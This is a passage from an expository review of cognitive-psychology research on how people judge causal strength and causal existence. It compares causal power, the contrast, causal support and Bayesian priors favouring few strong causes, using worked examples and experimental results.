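Later work confirms that the wording of the question affects people's answers. Griffiths and Tenenbaum report that Collins and Shanks also got answers closer to causal power when they asked a counterfactual question, one about what would happen to people who had not taken the medicine. Shou and Smithson (2015) found that the average and spread of answers depended on whether they asked people if a link existed, how strong it was, or what would happen next.

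Students can also answer the precise question without estimating causal power as Cheng defines it. The question is about people without headaches, so the right answer is the probability of sufficiency, which the formula gives even if the medicine's success depends on the background. For the second medicine in the table, a student only has to notice that 24 of the 36 patients would have been free of headaches without it, and that 18 of those 24 got one. The experiment shows that people can exclude cases in which the cause could not make a visible difference, but not that they assume the cause would work equally often in those cases.

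### Judging whether a link exists

Griffiths and Tenenbaum explain the awkward ratings differently. They argue that when a question is vague, people often judge whether a causal link exists rather than how strong it is. A strong link can be doubtful in a tiny sample, and a weak one can be nearly certain in a huge sample, so people's ratings need not follow either power or the contrast.

*Causal support* compares the hypothesis that C has no influence on the effect with the hypothesis that C and the background combine as a noisy-OR. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities of the observed data under the two hypotheses. Each probability is an average over every possible strength, with all strengths equally likely beforehand.

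Suppose a doctor treats one patient with a new medicine and the patient recovers. If the medicine does nothing, the probability of recovery is w, which averages 1/2. If it may work, with strength p, the probability is w + p − wp, which averages 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4. The recovery is therefore 1.5 times as probable if there is a link, and the causal support is log 1.5, or 0.41. Support rises to 0.73 if three out of three treated patients recover, and to 1.29 if 20 out of 20 do. Adding 20 untreated patients who all stay ill raises it to 23.3. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 20 people to order five cards, four showing these results and one showing no data. Fifteen people chose exactly the order that causal support predicts. Cheng's formula and the contrast give no value for the cards without untreated patients.

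Causal support also explains how people rate rays that made no difference. If viruses mutate in none of the 16 dishes, the data are nine times as probable without a link as with one. If they mutate in all 16, the data are about 1.4 times as probable with a link. On this account, ratings rise from 9 towards the middle of the scale because people become more uncertain whether there is a link, and they need not have misperceived anything.

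The table gives the correlation between each measure and people's average ratings in the disputed experiments. Griffiths and Tenenbaum first stretched or compressed each measure's scale to fit the ratings as well as possible, so the correlations mostly reflect how well each measure matches the pattern of the ratings, not their absolute values.

| Experiment | Contrast | Causal power | Causal support |
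|---|---|---|---|
| Buehner and Cheng, rays | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Buehner and Cheng, vaccines | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Lober and Shanks, summaries | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.99 |

Causal support fits the data from both sides, which is impressive for a measure whose only adjustable part is the scaling. Only causal support and chi-squared, a standard test of association, correctly predict one pattern in people's ratings. When Lober and Shanks kept the contrast at 0.4 and presented the data in summary form, people gave the lowest ratings to the middle case, where the effect rose from 12 in 30 to 24 in 30. A difference of that size arises by chance more easily there than when the effect rises from 0 or reaches 30 in 30. Griffiths and Tenenbaum found the same pattern with 108 students and 100 mice in each group, but there chi-squared fitted the ratings slightly better than causal support did, with a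 correlation of 0.965 against 0.952.

Varying the sample size is another way to test whether people judge by the contrast or causal power, because neither depends on it. Twenty people ranked cards by how likely it seemed that a chemical caused a gene to switch on. Seventeen ranked 25 of 50 against 0 of 50 highest, followed by 10 of 20 against 0 of 20, then 2 of 4 against 0 of 4. When the gene never switched on in either group, 16 people ranked the largest sample as the least likely to involve a cause. Because the question was about likelihood, the result shows that people can judge whether a link exists, but not that they do so when asked how strong it is. In an earlier study by the psychologist Peter White, the total number of cases had no significant effect on people's ratings.

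Griffiths and Tenenbaum accept that counterfactual questions call for an estimate of strength, and that answers to them should follow causal power.

### Expecting few causes and strong ones

Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning*, argue that causal support gives too much weight to sample size. In experiments by co-author Mimi Liljeholm, people judging whether a causal link existed relied more on causal power and the base rate, and less on the number of cases, than causal support predicts.

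Their own model keeps the noisy-OR equation but replaces the assumption that all strengths are equally likely beforehand. They suppose that people expect an effect to have few causes and expect each real cause to be strong. For a cause that may produce the effect, the prior probability of each pair of strengths is proportional to

e^(−5w − 5(1 − p)) + e^(−5(1 − w) − 5p)

This is highest when C always produces the effect and the background never does (w = 0, p = 1), and when the background always does and C never does (w = 1, p = 0). The number 5 sets how strongly people hold the expectation, and replacing it with 0 makes all strengths equally likely again.

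Suppose the effect occurs in 12 of 16 cases without C and in all 16 with it. Cheng's formula gives a power of 1. If all strengths are equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after seeing the data is about 0.76. With the prior above, it is about 0.55, because the background often produces the effect and people who expect only one strong cause will doubt that C is another. The prior matters less as the sample grows.

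When C is a preventer, only the background can produce the effect, so C doesn't lose credit in this way. Lu and colleagues therefore predict that people will rate a strong preventer higher than an equally strong producer when the base rate is unfavourable, and a weak preventer lower than an equally weak producer when the base rate is ideal. The first experiment by Buehner and colleagues shows both patterns. At a power of 1 and the least favourable base rate, the vaccine was rated 72 and the ray 58. At a power of 0.25 and the ideal base rate, the vaccine was rated 21 and the ray 34. But different students rated the vaccine and the ray, using different stories and the ambiguous question.

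Lu and colleagues ran their own test on 74 students, using a single story about proteins that switch a gene on or off. Students estimated how many of 100 DNA strands would change if exposed to the protein. Before exposure, the gene was off in every strand if the protein was a producing cause and on in every strand if it was a preventive one. Estimates differed greatly with causal power and were reliably higher for preventive causes. The difference between preventive and producing causes did not vary reliably across conditions, so the experiment supports the first prediction better than the second.

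They tested four models, each combining either the noisy-OR or a simple sum of strengths with one of the two priors, on their own experiments and 17 earlier ones. They report that the noisy-OR model with their prior accounts for judgments of both strength and existence. But for judgments of existence they add a second preference for strong causes, with its own adjustable parameter, which may explain part of the better fit.

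Lu and colleagues defend a prior for few, strong causes against the possible objection that most effects have many weak ones. They argue that people with limited memory will notice and learn the strong causes first, so their experience will be biased towards such causes whatever the world is like.

### What people assume about causes they cannot see

In all these experiments, the researchers kept the background the same with and without the cause, and some told people so. The experiments therefore don't show whether people assume this on their own. Luhmann and Ahn had criticized the theory's assumptions, and Cheng and Novick (2005) had replied. In 2007, Luhmann and Ahn proposed that people work out during learning whether an unobserved cause is present in each case, and use these guesses to judge the strength of both the observed and the unobserved cause. They found that a model that learns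 this way described people's judgments better than existing models did.

People's guesses about unobserved causes can make those causes seem to depend on C when they don't. When C and the effect are both present, C can explain the effect, so people may not suspect an unobserved cause. In the main example, someone who never suspects one in those cases would estimate C's power at 0.6 instead of 0.5.

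In 2007, Hagmayer and Waldmann directly tested the assumption that unobserved causes are independent of the observed one. People learned about one cause and one effect, by watching in the first experiment and by setting the cause themselves in the second. Some said after each case whether they thought an unobserved cause was present, and others were asked only at the end. Case-by-case judgments tended to make the two causes dependent, while judgments made at the end were closer to independence. So people may hold something like Cheng's assumption when they consider all the evidence together, without applying it to each case.

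### Carrying a judgment to a new setting

If people estimate causal power, they should expect it to stay the same in other settings, even where the contrast changes. Liljeholm and Cheng tested this in 2007 by showing people several studies of the same medicine with different base rates and asking whether the medicine worked the same way in each study or interacted with something that differed between them.

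People tended to treat a medicine as the same cause across studies when its power was constant, and to suspect an interaction when the contrast was constant but the power varied. This supports Cheng's theory more directly than ratings of a single study do, because people compared studies and did not have to put a number on strength. The wording of a rating scale is therefore less of a problem, but the medicines were invented and the researchers controlled the background causes.
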